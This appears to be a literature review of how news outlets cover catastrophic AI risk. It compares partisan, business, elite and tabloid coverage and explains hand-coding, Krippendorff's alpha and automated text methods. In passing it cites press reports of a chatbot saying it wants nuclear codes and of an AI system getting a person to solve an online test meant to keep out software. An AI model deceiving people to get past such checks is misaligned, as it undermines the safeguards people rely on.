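In coverage of AI's harms, right-leaning outlets mention human extinction slightly more often than left-leaning ones, though the difference may be due as much to which websites the researchers could collect as to politics. There is some evidence that business newspapers cover AI more favorably than other papers do. But nobody seems to have directly compared how elite newspapers, tabloids and the technology press cover catastrophic risk.

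### What partisan outlets warn about

The best evidence on outlets' politics comes from the six-country study by Allaham and colleagues, which includes 7,983 American articles that reported a harm from AI. (One passage gives 7,893, but only 7,983 fits the study's totals.) They grouped these articles by the political leaning of the 69 websites that published them, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent site whose fact-checkers put outlets in categories such as left, left-centre or least biased. An article could count under several kinds of risk.

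| Kind of risk | Left-biased outlets | Right-biased outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Left-biased and right-biased outlets often meant opposite things by the same risk. In right-biased outlets, malicious use included governments making AI "woke", and discrimination included Google's Gemini showing America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-biased outlets worried about people using AI to spread far-right content, and about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. The high figure for discrimination in right-biased outlets therefore doesn't mean that they were the most concerned about minorities.

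Right-biased and left-biased outlets differed in another way in the category for AI safety, failures and limitations, which combines loss of control with ordinary malfunctions. Right-biased outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind or escaping human control, while left-biased outlets wrote about unreliable systems, for example describing ChatGPT's guardrails as crude and easy to break. Allaham and colleagues found no politicised language on either side in this category.

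The researchers illustrate this contrast with quotations and don't count how many articles fit it, but their figures imply an upper limit. About 20% of all the American articles fell into the safety category. A chi-square test, which adds up how far each political group departs from the average, gave a result of 16.56. That is low enough that the right-biased share can be at most about eight percentage points above the average. So at most about 28% of right-biased articles mentioned any risk in the category, and some of those may have been about faulty software.

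*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets and found a political split. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, including automation, investment and national security, while left-leaning outlets stressed ethics, including discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy. Industry prompted most of the articles and supplied more of the sources than any other group.

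The American results only partly match this. Right-biased American outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-biased ones, because they included bias against conservatives. They also wrote the least about economic harm. The British split may not have lasted, since Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in British headlines a few years later. Brennen and colleagues describe a split over economics and ethics, so their findings can't show which side wrote more about extinction.

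### How big is the gap on extinction?

In their 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues measured existential risk separately and found it in 9.1% of articles about AI's harms in right-biased outlets and 6.8% of those in left-biased ones. The relative difference was much larger for environmental harm, which appeared in 2.4% of these articles in left-biased outlets and 0.7% in right-biased ones.

A gap of 2.3 percentage points could be due to chance. If the North American outlets had the same political mix as the American ones in the six-country study, the 27-country study contained roughly 800 right-biased and 1,000 left-biased articles about harm, which gives the gap a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because articles from the same website tend to resemble each other and some of GPT-4o's existential risk labels were wrong.

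Geography probably explains part of the gap too. European outlets mentioned existential risk more often than North American ones (9.0% against 6.7%), and a much larger share of right-biased than left-biased articles came from Europe. Right-biased outlets published 12.1% of the European articles and left-biased outlets only 2.5%, whereas in the United States left-biased articles outnumbered right-biased ones by about two to one. On the same assumption about the political mix, this regional difference would produce a gap of about 0.8 points even if politics made no difference within either region.

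Right-biased articles may also simply mention more kinds of harm. In North America, right-biased outlets had the highest figures for societal risks (58.8%, against 50.9% for the region as a whole) and for legal and rights-related risks (42.9% against 32.9%). If right-biased articles typically list more dangers than other articles do, they will mention extinction more often even if the outlets have no special interest in it.

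Right-biased outlets came first on societal risk in the 27-country study but last on socioeconomic harm in the six-country study, and the difference seems to come from how the studies categorize manipulation. The 27-country study counts deception and political manipulation as "societal", along with jobs, while the six-country study puts deliberate manipulation under malicious use. Right-biased outlets seem to have written a lot about manipulation and relatively little about jobs.

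The regional comparisons are weaker still. Allaham and colleagues report that right-biased outlets in Oceania overemphasise existential risk, which appears in 23.1% of their articles, and that 61.5% mention societal risks. Those percentages match 3 and 8 articles out of 13, and the researchers say that right-biased outlets are only marginally present there. In Asia, the 25 right-biased articles led on both existential and environmental risk, although right-biased outlets elsewhere tended to ignore environmental risk. Such inconsistencies are to be expected in a sample this small.

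### What a website's rating can hide

In the American part of the six-country study, right-biased outlets published 5.8% of the articles, or about 460. Five websites published 430 of these: Hot Air, NewsBusters, The Daily Caller, RedState and The Patriot Post. These sites publish a lot of political commentary and don't represent conservative news in general well. A change of editors at one or two of them could change the figures for the whole American right.

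A quarter of the right-biased articles come from NewsBusters, a site whose main purpose is to criticise other media. A program could easily record its complaints about "AI doomerism" as coverage of existential risk, so a higher figure for right-biased outlets might partly reflect conservative irritation with the subject. Nobody has checked how many of the articles endorse the warnings, report them neutrally or mock them.

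In the other groups, political leaning is hard to separate from the type of publication. Mashable, which covers technology and entertainment, supplied 347 of the roughly 980 left-biased articles. A site that reviews apps and gadgets has an obvious reason to cover malfunctioning chatbots, whatever its politics. This could explain much of the contrast between left-biased articles about unreliable systems and right-biased articles about extinction.

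Something similar happened among right-centre outlets, where Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business supplied about 93% of the articles. This group had the highest share of socioeconomic and environmental risks, at 40.2%, and right-biased outlets had the lowest, at 25.7%. The gap probably reflects subject matter rather than political leaning, since business magazines cover the economy more than political blogs do.

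A rating for a whole website also gives every article on it the same politics. A guest column by a conservative in The Washington Post counts as left-centre, and an agency report about the extinction statement would count as left, right or neither depending on which site reprinted it. Researchers could avoid this by comparing only news reports written by each outlet's own staff and coding opinion pieces separately.

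### Tone across the political spectrum

Two studies with more conservative articles measured the tone of AI coverage rather than its treatment of catastrophic risk. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere, analysed 7,840 articles and found liberal-leaning outlets more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones. It statistically linked the difference to liberal outlets' greater concern that AI magnifies social biases.

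PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* reports that the articles dated from May 2019 to May 2021 and mentioned either "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence". George Floyd was murdered midway through that period, in May 2020. According to DT Next's *Liberal media more negative towards AI than conservative media*, Yi told reporters that the killing had heightened concern about social bias and made coverage of AI even more negative.

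This is compatible with the figures for extinction, because an outlet can cover AI negatively without mentioning extinction. The study also ended 18 months before ChatGPT's release, and a search for "algorithm" returns articles about social media feeds as well as AI.

Paluch's (2026) master's thesis, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, analysed 14,752 American articles from 14 outlets. Nearly half of the articles (7,140) came from right-leaning outlets. A program scored each article's tone by counting positive and negative words. Tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, by about 0.03 standard deviations a year, and the change was similar in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

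Paluch also counted hopeful and threatening language about the future, and found that the balance shifted towards hope, mostly because of centrist outlets. News about AI could therefore sound gloomier about the present while sounding more hopeful about the future. This is a problem for anyone who treats negative tone as a sign of catastrophic warnings, which are about the future.

The one sharp partisan difference appeared around the release of ChatGPT. Paluch compared the trends in tone during the 30 days before and after the release, and found that the trend turned downwards in right-leaning outlets and upwards in left-leaning and centrist ones. These short-term results are somewhat doubtful. The change on the right would add up to about one standard deviation over 30 days, which is far larger than the long-term trend. The same method implies that tone in centrist outlets fell by almost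 eight standard deviations after the release of GPT-1, a little-noticed forerunner of ChatGPT, in June 2018. No newspaper's tone changes that much in a month, and the most likely explanation seems to be that there were too few articles on either side of the release.

### Business, religious and technology publications

Vergeer (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Press*, compared AI coverage in every Dutch newspaper from 2000 to 2018, grouping them by type rather than political leaning. Business newspapers were generally more favourable to AI than national ones, as Allaham and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Vicsek and colleagues similarly found that the Wall Street Journal leaned towards AI's benefits.

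Dutch religious newspapers wrote less about AI than other Dutch papers did. Vergeer found this notable because some AI topics have religious overtones, including consciousness and the singularity, the idea that machines might one day improve themselves beyond human understanding or control. Robots that play football were one of the most persistent AI subjects in the Dutch press as a whole, and its tone stayed balanced between positive and negative throughout.

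The business press can have a favourable tone and still publish frequent warnings. Fortune covered the pause letter, for example, and investors have good reason to read about a risk that might bring heavy regulation. A business paper could mention extinction in as many articles as a general newspaper and still look more positive because it also publishes hundreds of stories about profits.

The evidence on the technology press is thinner. In a review of earlier research, Paluch describes a study by Jain and Ranganathan, who found that both positive and negative language increased in technology-focused news after 2022. The coverage became more emotional, not just more worried. A measure that subtracts negative words from positive ones could miss this change, and neither that measure nor separate counts of positive and negative words can isolate coverage of extinction.

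CAIS's *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage* summarises a German study by Fischer and Puschmann, who collected over 16,000 articles and posts from leading media and specialist blogs between 2005 and 2020. Business topics made up 42.5% of the total, social and political topics 31.5% and technology 26%. These percentages combine the leading media with the blogs, so they can't show whether the blogs wrote more about the dangers.

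### Why elite papers and tabloids rarely meet in one study

Many researchers study only elite newspapers, as Cools and colleagues, Fast and Horvitz, and Shen did. These newspapers have long, searchable archives, and politicians and other journalists read them. But a corpus of elite newspapers contains no tabloids, so it can't support claims about the media as a whole.

Chuan and colleagues included a tabloid, the New York Post, but The New York Times supplied most of their 399 articles, leaving at most about 160 for the other four papers. Only 34 articles in the whole sample were about threats, so the New York Post can't have supplied enough of them for a useful comparison.

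Researchers who collect articles from free websites can miss elite papers. Ryazanov and colleagues' corpus includes the Daily Mail but not The New York Times. Allaham and colleagues lost many articles to paywalls but still obtained some from elite papers. Their American articles can be regrouped by type of publication, using only the largest outlets.

| Type | Outlets | Articles | Share of American articles |
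|---|---|---|---|
| Business and finance | Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider, CNBC, Benzinga, Fox Business, Quartz | 3,142 | 39.4% |
| Elite newspapers | The Washington Post, The New York Times | 869 | 10.9% |
| Technology | Wired, Mashable | 782 | 9.8% |
| Right-biased sites | Hot Air, NewsBusters, The Daily Caller, RedState, The Patriot Post | 430 | 5.4% |

Business publications dominate the corpus, and tabloids are nearly absent. The New York Post is not among the five largest outlets in any political group, and in the two right-leaning groups, all the outlets outside the top five together supplied only about 40 articles. In the British part of the study, four broadsheets or former broadsheets (The Guardian, The Telegraph, The Independent and The Times) published 72% of the articles. We can therefore learn little about tabloids even from a corpus of mostly free websites.

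Vicsek and colleagues found few mentions of threats to humanity's existence in elite American papers, while Ryazanov and colleagues found many on popular free sites, but this contrast may not reflect the type of outlet. The first team's articles all predate ChatGPT, and the second team looked only at sentences about danger. Those differences in date and denominator could account for the whole contrast.

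The limited evidence suggests that elite papers, and not only tabloids, covered catastrophic AI risk. Hawking and his co-authors published their warning in The Independent, and Jones found his killer-robot articles on the websites of papers such as The New York Times and The Guardian. Tabloids may well have run more such stories, or given them bigger headlines and less explanation, but Jones's thesis can't show whether they did because he didn't look at any tabloids.

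The articles needed for a direct comparison already exist. Yi and colleagues' corpus includes The New York Times, The Washington Post, The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, so it could be used to compare three elite papers with a tabloid before ChatGPT. The study's conservative group combined The Wall Street Journal, a business daily, with the New York Post, a tabloid, so the published result can't separate politics from type of newspaper. For the months after the release, Ryazanov and colleagues' corpus includes the BBC and the Daily Mail. Coders could take an equal number of AI articles from each, record whether extinction or loss of control is the main subject or a passing mention, and note whether the writer accepts the warning. They would have to exclude agency reports first, because two outlets that publish the same report will look alike even if their own journalists cover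 the subject differently.

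## How do researchers code articles by hand, and how well do they agree?

Two careful readers can disagree about whether an article mentions human extinction. Researchers who code by hand therefore write down their rules, train people to apply them, and measure how often the coders agree. Published agreement on AI news ranges from almost perfect to barely acceptable, and the highest figure comes from the easiest task. Most of these figures cover several categories at once, so they are weak evidence of how well coders agree about extinction in particular.

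### Writing the rule

Suppose a team wants to find articles containing the idea that AI could end or permanently disempower humanity. The codebook first needs a definition, such as "The writer, or anyone the writer quotes, raises the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently take away people's control over their future." The word "permanently" excludes stories about software taking over a call centre.

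Published definitions of existential risk vary widely. Allaham and colleagues define it as extinction or the collapse of civilisation. They leave loss of control out of the definition but include it in their examples, so a coder who followed only the definition might miss articles that the researchers would count. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, uses a much broader definition that includes the singularity, AI "taking control" of humans, and autonomous weapons. Horváthová would count a story about a drone that picks its own targets as existential risk, while Allaham and colleagues would probably put it under violence and extremism, which covers AI in warfare.

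The team also needs a rule for articles that mention extinction only to dismiss it. Vicsek and colleagues had their coders record a cost of AI if an article presented it as possible or certain, but not if the article claimed it was unlikely. A column arguing that extinction is science fiction would therefore not count. This rule makes sense for studying how newspapers weigh AI's costs and benefits, but a team that wants to know how often readers encounter the idea of extinction needs to count dismissive columns too.

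The simplest solution is to code separately whether the idea of extinction appears, how prominent it is, and whether the writer accepts it, rejects it or only reports it. The team can then count all mentions, or only the articles that are mainly about it and take it seriously.

Much of a good codebook covers borderline cases. Most of the examples below come from articles quoted by Horváthová, by Vicsek and colleagues, and by Yadlin and Marciano in *Hallucinating a political future* (2024), a study of news about ChatGPT.

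| What the article contains | Does the idea appear? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Guardian column that calls talk of extinction "silly" | Yes | The writer discusses the idea and rejects it |
| "The dangers of AI", with no explanation | No | Nobody says what the danger is |
| A worry that people have "spawned something we cannot govern" | Doubtful | It suggests loss of control, but not clearly a permanent one |
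| A chatbot telling journalists that it wants to steal nuclear codes | No | The article reports a chatbot's output, and nobody draws a conclusion about humanity |
| A weapon that chooses its own targets | No | It can kill people without threatening humanity |
| Vladimir Putin letting robots set their own goals, so that they seek more power | Yes, if the article says people could lose control for good | A person starts the process, but the machines end up in charge |

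Another team could reasonably make some of these decisions differently, but the coders within a study should all follow the same ones, and readers should be able to find out what they were.

### Training coders and settling disputes

The three students who coded for Vicsek and colleagues learned the method and the coding scheme, then practised on a range of examples with one of the researchers. Practice usually exposes gaps in the rules. For example, one coder might count a joke about the Terminator while another ignores it, and the team then adds a rule about jokes. Once the rules are settled, the coders should work alone on articles they have not discussed.

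Having two people code every article takes a lot of work, so many teams do it only for a sample and have one person code each remaining article. Vicsek and colleagues, for example, tested agreement on part of their corpus. The sample has to be large enough to include the codes that matter, which is difficult if only three articles in a hundred mention extinction.

Coders can settle disputes by talking them through, as the two coders in the Chilean study by Bucchi and colleagues did, or a third person can decide. Teams have to measure agreement before settling disputes, because a successful discussion always brings it to 100%. Ryazanov and colleagues instead published both coders' results side by side. In both sets of results, sentences about danger blamed AI roughly twice as often after ChatGPT's release.

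Trained coders can still disagree. The same two coders also judged how far 390 other sentences described AI in human terms. They agreed on 65% of the sentences from before ChatGPT's release and 59.5% of those from after it. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the coders' backgrounds. The coder trained in computer science was more likely to see a standard technical term, such as "machine learning", or no human comparison. The coder trained in social science more often saw a sentence as giving AI human abilities.

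Even careful coders can disagree in this way, and coding more sentences would not reduce the disagreement. They could easily disagree about extinction in a similar way. A coder who works on AI safety might read "loss of control" as a reference to human disempowerment, while one who studies discrimination might think of a welfare office that can't explain its software's decisions.

### How Krippendorff's alpha works

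Raw agreement is the percentage of texts to which coders give the same code. It can be misleading, because two people who tossed coins instead of reading would agree about half the time. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they do no better than chance, and negative if they do worse. Krippendorff usually advises relying on a code only if alpha is at least 0.8, drawing tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and discarding anything lower. These limits are conventions, and a researcher looking for a large difference can tolerate more error than one looking for a small one.

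The sentences about danger coded by Ryazanov and colleagues show how much the correction can matter. In 200 sentences from after ChatGPT's release, one coder marked AI as the source of danger in 128 (64%) and the other in 135 (67.5%). They reported agreement above 75%. The coders used three categories, but the calculation is easier with two, based on whether or not AI is the source of the danger. The counts in the table below are illustrative and match the two coders' totals.

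| | Second coder: AI is the source | Second coder: it is not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: AI is the source | 107 | 21 | 128 |
| First coder: it is not | 28 | 44 | 72 |
| Total | 135 | 65 | 200 |

The coders disagree on 21 + 28 = 49 sentences, so observed disagreement is 49 ÷ 200 = 0.245, and raw agreement is 75.5%.

The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two codes drawn at random from all 400 differ. Since 263 codes mark a sentence as blaming AI and 137 don't, that probability is 2 × 263 × 137 ÷ (400 × 399), or about 0.452. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.245 ÷ 0.452, or about 0.46, well below the usual limits. It is so low because both coders marked about two thirds of the sentences as blaming AI, and would have agreed on more than half of the sentences by chance.

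The real figure is probably higher, because with three categories the coders were less likely to agree by chance. For example, if they agreed on 80% of the sentences in each period, alpha would be about 0.6 for the later sentences and 0.7 for the earlier ones, in which the three categories were more evenly balanced. The coding was rather rough, but the change it measured was large. Relying on the same coding for a change of five percentage points would be much riskier.

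### Why rare codes are difficult

Coders can agree on nearly every article but still disagree on most of the relevant ones. In this invented example, two coders read 200 articles and disagree on six each time.

| | Both say yes | Only one says yes | Both say no | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common code | 97 | 6 | 97 | 97% | 0.94 |
| Rare code | 3 | 6 | 191 | 97% | 0.49 |
| Rare code, no overlap | 0 | 6 | 194 | 97% | −0.01 |

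In the last row, each coder found three articles about extinction, but they had none in common. Raw agreement is still 97%, because neither coder thought the other 194 articles were about extinction. Someone who answered "no" for every article without reading any would agree with either coder more than 98% of the time.

Some researchers find alpha too harsh in such cases, since the coders in the second row agreed that 191 articles did not mention extinction. That objection is fair if the question is how many articles to rule out. But the number of articles that did mention extinction is three if both coders must say yes, six by either coder's count alone, and nine if one yes is enough.

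Alpha is also unstable for rare codes. If the coders had each found six articles and agreed on four instead of three, alpha would have risen from 0.49 to 0.66. A team can get a steadier result by adding articles likely to mention extinction to its test sample, such as ones found by searching for the word. Alpha then applies only to the enriched sample, and it doesn't measure how many articles the coders would miss when the subject appears without an obvious keyword. Teams should also report how many articles each coder marked and how many both marked, since those numbers are easy to understand.

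### The published figures compared

The studies below measured agreement on different tasks, and some of them did not correct for chance.

| Study | What the coders read | Texts coded twice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues | One-sentence summaries of harms | 1,060 | Alpha 0.97 |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Whole articles | Part of a corpus of 208 | Alpha generally above 0.80 |
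| Bucchi and colleagues | Headlines | 30 | Alpha 0.67 to 0.84 |
| Ryazanov and colleagues, danger | Sentences | 400 | Above 75%, not corrected for chance |
| Ryazanov and colleagues, human terms | Sentences | 390 | 65% and 59.5%, not corrected for chance |

An alpha of 0.97 is very high for a scheme with about thirty categories, and means that the two coders differed on only about 30 of the 1,060 summaries. One reason is that a language model had already done the hardest part by reducing each harm to a single sentence. Two people are much more likely to agree about a sentence that says AI could end the human race than about a long article that only hints at it.

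The two coders started with 16 existing categories, set aside the summaries that didn't fit, and used those to build new categories, including existential risk. They revised the definitions throughout. Allaham and colleagues say the two worked independently, but people who have just revised a definition together should find it easier to agree about the examples that prompted the revision. A stricter test would have given fixed definitions and new summaries to two new coders.

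Even if it were fair, an overall alpha of 0.97 would be weak evidence that the coders agreed about existential risk, because only 38 of the 1,060 summaries belong to that category. If the coders had disagreed on 19 of those 38 and agreed on everything else, the overall alpha would have been 0.98. Researchers who want to make claims about existential risk need to publish a separate alpha for that category.

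Bucchi and colleagues published separate figures for their four codes, which follow Entman's definition of a frame. Alpha was 0.84 for the problem, 0.79 for its cause, 0.68 for the moral judgement and 0.67 for the remedy. This order makes sense, since a headline usually names a problem but rarely has room for a solution. With only 30 headlines, one more disagreement would have lowered alpha by at least about 0.03, putting the last two codes below Krippendorff's lower limit. The researchers call the agreement "acceptable to solid", which is reasonable for the first two codes but generous for the last two. They used this coding only to check the frames suggested by their topic model, so the study's main results don't depend on it.

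Vicsek and colleagues had the hardest task, since their students coded whole articles on 40 variables. Alpha was generally above 0.80, which is a good result for that task. Any exceptions are most likely among the rare codes, since a test sample of 40 articles might contain, for example, only one that mentions a threat to humanity.

### What 208 articles can show

Vicsek and colleagues selected articles that the ProQuest news database listed under artificial intelligence as a main subject and that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph. For the year to June 2022, this left 60 articles from The New York Times, 48 from The Washington Post and 100 from The Wall Street Journal. These criteria excluded articles that mention AI only in passing.

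A corpus of this size can reveal large differences. Benefits were dominant in 71% of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, such as its developers or sellers, compared with 12% of the 41 articles that quoted nobody with such a stake. A gap of 59 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also found that academics tended to be positive about systems they were building. Sorting sources only into "business" and "university" would have hidden this.

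The corpus is too small for precise claims about rare subjects. Activists appeared in only eight articles, seven of which emphasised costs. In a larger set of similar articles, the share emphasising costs could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

The same problem affects mentions of extinction. Vicsek and colleagues say that a threat to humanity's existence came up in "a few" articles, and they left it out of a chart of costs found in at least 5% of the corpus, so it appeared in at most ten of the 208 articles. Suppose it appeared in six, or 2.9%. If the 208 articles were a random sample of a much larger body of news, what true shares would be consistent with that result?

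- If the true share were about 1.1%, a sample of 208 would contain two such articles on average. It would contain six or more about one time in forty.
- If the true share were about 6.2%, a sample would contain about 13 on average. It would contain six or fewer about one time in forty.

A count of six articles is reasonably compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 6%. For massive job losses, which the coders found in five articles, the same calculation gives a range of about 1% to 5.5%.

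Changes in a rare frame are hard to detect in a small sample. If a second team coded 208 articles from the following year and found the extinction frame in 12 of them, up from 6, the increase could easily be random variation. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6%, researchers would need about 750 articles from each year.

The 208 articles seem to be all those that met the selection rules, not a random sample, so there is no sampling error in describing what those three newspapers published that year. The range matters when someone uses the study as evidence about other newspapers or other years. Coding errors matter in either case. If the coders wrongly saw an extinction threat in one in a hundred of the articles that had none, about two of the six would be mistakes.

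Category boundaries can matter even more. Vicsek and colleagues had a separate code for unforeseen risks and AI as a "run-away train", which appeared in 9% of the articles, or about 19. A team coding for permanent disempowerment might include some of these, and depending on how many, its total could be several times the number of articles that mention a threat to humanity's existence.

### What close reading adds

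Some researchers look for patterns as they read instead of using a fixed codebook. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, searched a Lexis news database for British articles published from 1 January to 30 May 2023. They kept 671 whose headlines included a term such as "AI", "ChatGPT" or "Bard" and were clearly about the technology. There were five times as many headlines in May as in January. They read the headlines, gave them provisional codes, and refined the codes into six themes.

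The most common theme was "Impending Danger", with 248 headlines (37%). Explanations of what AI is came second, with 26%. The others were harmful uses, helpful uses, humour and experiments by reporters, such as getting a chatbot to write something. Roe and Perkins conclude that British headlines were often sensational and leaned towards warnings, and that only a minority dealt with anything useful.

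The 37% covers headlines about impending danger of any kind, not only extinction. Of the study's three examples, one is about robots taking people's jobs, and another quotes a warning of "significant harm" without saying who would be harmed. Only the third, in which Elon Musk warns of "annihilation", is clearly about extinction. Horváthová cites the 37% as evidence that fears of an AI takeover have emerged, which shows how easily a broad label can take on a narrower meaning when another researcher uses it.

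Headlines can also mislead readers about an article because they are written to attract attention, according to earlier research cited by Roe and Perkins. Roe and Perkins's result is therefore good evidence of what people saw while scrolling through the news that spring, but weaker evidence of what the articles said. They drew their themes from the headlines themselves, so someone would have to turn the themes into a codebook and apply it to another year's headlines to find out whether 37% is unusual.

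Yadlin and Marciano read whole articles from the three days with the most coverage of ChatGPT between November 2022 and October 2023. A data service found 16,600 English-language items from that period with ChatGPT in the headline or as the subject. The three days had 479 of these items in total, and the researchers analysed 294. The main story on 7 February 2023 was the launch of Google's chatbot Bard. On 2 May it was Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and on 16 May it was testimony to the US Senate by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

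The researchers divided each article into the parts of a story, including its setting, the event that causes trouble, and the resolution. In political coverage, they found two stories of fear. In one, AI itself is the threat because it spreads falsehoods, becomes smarter than people or takes away their control. In the other, the threat is people who use AI, especially foreign leaders such as Putin. Both stories usually end with a call for regulation.

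Counting the word "existential" would combine these two stories, although they suggest different remedies. A government that sees the machine as the threat might want to stop companies from building it, while one that fears foreign rivals might want its own companies to build it first. Yadlin and Marciano quote coverage of senators who were reluctant to restrict the industry too tightly because it competes with China. Hinton appears in both stories because he warned of machines that outsmart people and of "bad actors".

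The choice of days makes fear look more common than it was over the whole year. Hinton's warning was the main news on one of the three days, and senators questioned Altman about AI's dangers on another. Yadlin and Marciano say they preferred depth to a representative sample, so their study is best used to learn what kinds of fear appeared, not how often. They report that they agreed 94% of the time when identifying the parts of each story. This figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, and it doesn't show that two other researchers would have arrived at the same two fears. They also don't separate quotations from the journalist's own words. This reflects how an article reads as a whole, but it means they can't say how far reporters shared the fears of the people they quoted.

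Horváthová is the only one of these researchers to focus on extinction. She searched British newspapers from the six months after ChatGPT's release and found 423 articles, of which 196 were relevant. Most of those mentioned existential risk in passing. She grouped the relevant articles by newspaper, theme, stance and how central the risk was to the article, then chose five for close analysis, stopping when further articles seemed to add nothing new. The five came from the Daily Mail, The Independent, The Guardian, The Times and a Scottish regional paper.

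Even these five articles contain little about how AI would wipe people out. Typically, the writer quotes an influential person on the danger and then moves on to another subject, such as jobs, China or the Scottish economy. A coder would correctly record that the idea appears in all five, but most of them don't explain why anyone believes it. A count of mentions therefore doesn't measure how well the press explained the risk.

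Horváthová also looks at grammar. The Daily Mail article describes how an AI system got a person to solve an online test meant to keep out software, and says that "the hired hand duly obliged". She argues that such phrasing makes the machine sound like an independent being that gives people orders.

Her conclusions depend more on her own judgement than they would in a study with several coders. She acknowledges this and says that she has left-wing politics, opposes the focus on distant dangers, and began the project because she had noticed how much attention newspapers gave to the apocalypse. She also wrongly names Nick Bostrom as the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others set up.

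The Guardian column shows how the interpretation of an article can depend on who reads it. Its author rejects the idea of an AI apocalypse, and any codebook would record that. But Horváthová points out that he ends by calling AI an "alien" that even its engineers don't fully understand, which she sees as part of the same myth. Someone less sceptical of the extinction warnings could read the line as a description of a real technical problem, since developers often can't explain why their systems give a particular answer.

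## What can word lists, sentiment scores and topic models detect?

Software can count alarming words in thousands of articles, score how negative the language is, and group the articles by subject. These methods work well when a subject has its own vocabulary, but badly for catastrophic risk, because journalists use much the same words to report a warning about extinction, to ridicule it, and to describe trouble at a search engine. Researchers have still relied on these methods for much of what they say about the tone of AI news, including the claim that the press spreads "AI phobia".

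### Three methods, one headline

Take the invented headline "AI safety pioneer warns machines could destroy humanity".

In content analysis, a dictionary is a list of words that stand for a category. If a danger dictionary contains all forms of "warn", "threat", "risk", "destroy" and "extinction", a program finds two matches in the headline. For *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) built a dictionary after closely reading 180 articles. It uses words such as "privacy" and "discrimination" to detect mentions of surveillance, biased data, cyber-attacks and false information. It has no category for extinction or loss of control, so their finding that over half of their articles mention a risk is not evidence about coverage of catastrophe.

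The simplest sentiment tools give each listed word a positive or negative value and add up the values. If "safety" has a value of +2, "warn" −2 and "destroy" −3, a headline containing all three words scores −3. Other tools are classifiers, which are trained on texts that people have labelled as positive or negative and then score a new text as a whole. A classifier can take word order into account, but it is often hard to find out why it gave a particular score.

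A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same articles. The best-known kind, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. Headlines are too short for this, so it needs full articles. Suppose 60% of an article comes from a topic in which "safety" makes up 1% of the words, and 40% from a topic in which it makes up 5%. The expected share of "safety" in the article is then 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%. The program starts with only the actual word counts and adjusts the topics and mixtures until the expected counts fit them well.

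Researchers have to name the topics that LDA finds. In their study of Chilean news, Bucchi and colleagues tried models with between 2 and 15 topics. For each topic in the models they chose, three researchers independently read five typical articles, and the team also had a list of the topic's 30 most probable words. If a topic's list included "machine", "human", "future", "scientist" and "film", one team might call the topic "existential risk" and another "robots in science fiction". Both names would fit the words, but a search for research on catastrophe would turn up only the first.

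### How the methods miss catastrophe

The table below applies the same danger dictionary to four invented headlines. The sentiment scores use the values above, as well as −2 each for "threaten", "fear" and "lose" and +3 for "good".

| Headline | Danger words | Sentiment score | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety pioneer warns machines could destroy humanity | 2 | −3 | A warning of extinction |
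| AI safety pioneer disputes warning that machines could destroy humanity | 2 | −3 | A rejection of that warning |
| AI chatbots threaten to destroy Google's search business | 2 | −5 | Competition between companies |
| AI safety staff fear humans will lose control for good | 0 | +1 | A warning of permanent loss of control |

The dictionary can't distinguish between the first three headlines and misses the fourth. The sentiment score rates the Google headline as the most negative and the permanent loss of human control as mildly positive, because "safety" and "good" count as positive words. "Safety" is a particular problem because it is also the name of the research field that studies catastrophic risk, so a positive word often appears when the news mentions the people most likely to warn about extinction.

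Researchers can improve a dictionary by using phrases such as "human extinction" or "loss of control" instead of single words. This removes most of the business stories, but it also misses articles that express the same fear in other words, such as "AI might kill us all". Sceptical articles still match, because a columnist who dismisses the risk of human extinction also mentions it. Some sentiment tools take context into account, and the semantic-frame labels that Ryazanov and colleagues used at least record who is warning about what.

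Topic models have more trouble with sceptical articles, because researchers usually simplify the text first. Bucchi and colleagues, like Nguyen and Hekman, removed very common words and kept only nouns, verbs and adjectives. This removes "not" and "never", so the model cannot distinguish "AI will destroy humanity" from "AI will never destroy humanity".

### Why a topic is not a frame

A topic is what an article is about, while a frame, in Entman's sense, is the case it makes. A topic model would probably group the pause letter with Emily Bender's attack on talk of monsters, although their frames have almost nothing in common.

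Nguyen and Hekman used k-means, a method that puts each article in exactly one cluster, and settled on 14 clusters. They call these word clusters frames, but most of the names describe subjects, such as "A.I. & Healthcare" and "A.I. & Games". Ryazanov and colleagues criticise the study for treating subjects as frames, and for relying on word frequencies without a closer reading. Two people who coded 210 of the articles agreed with the program's choice of cluster in 90% of cases, which is a good result but confirms only that the clusters capture subjects.

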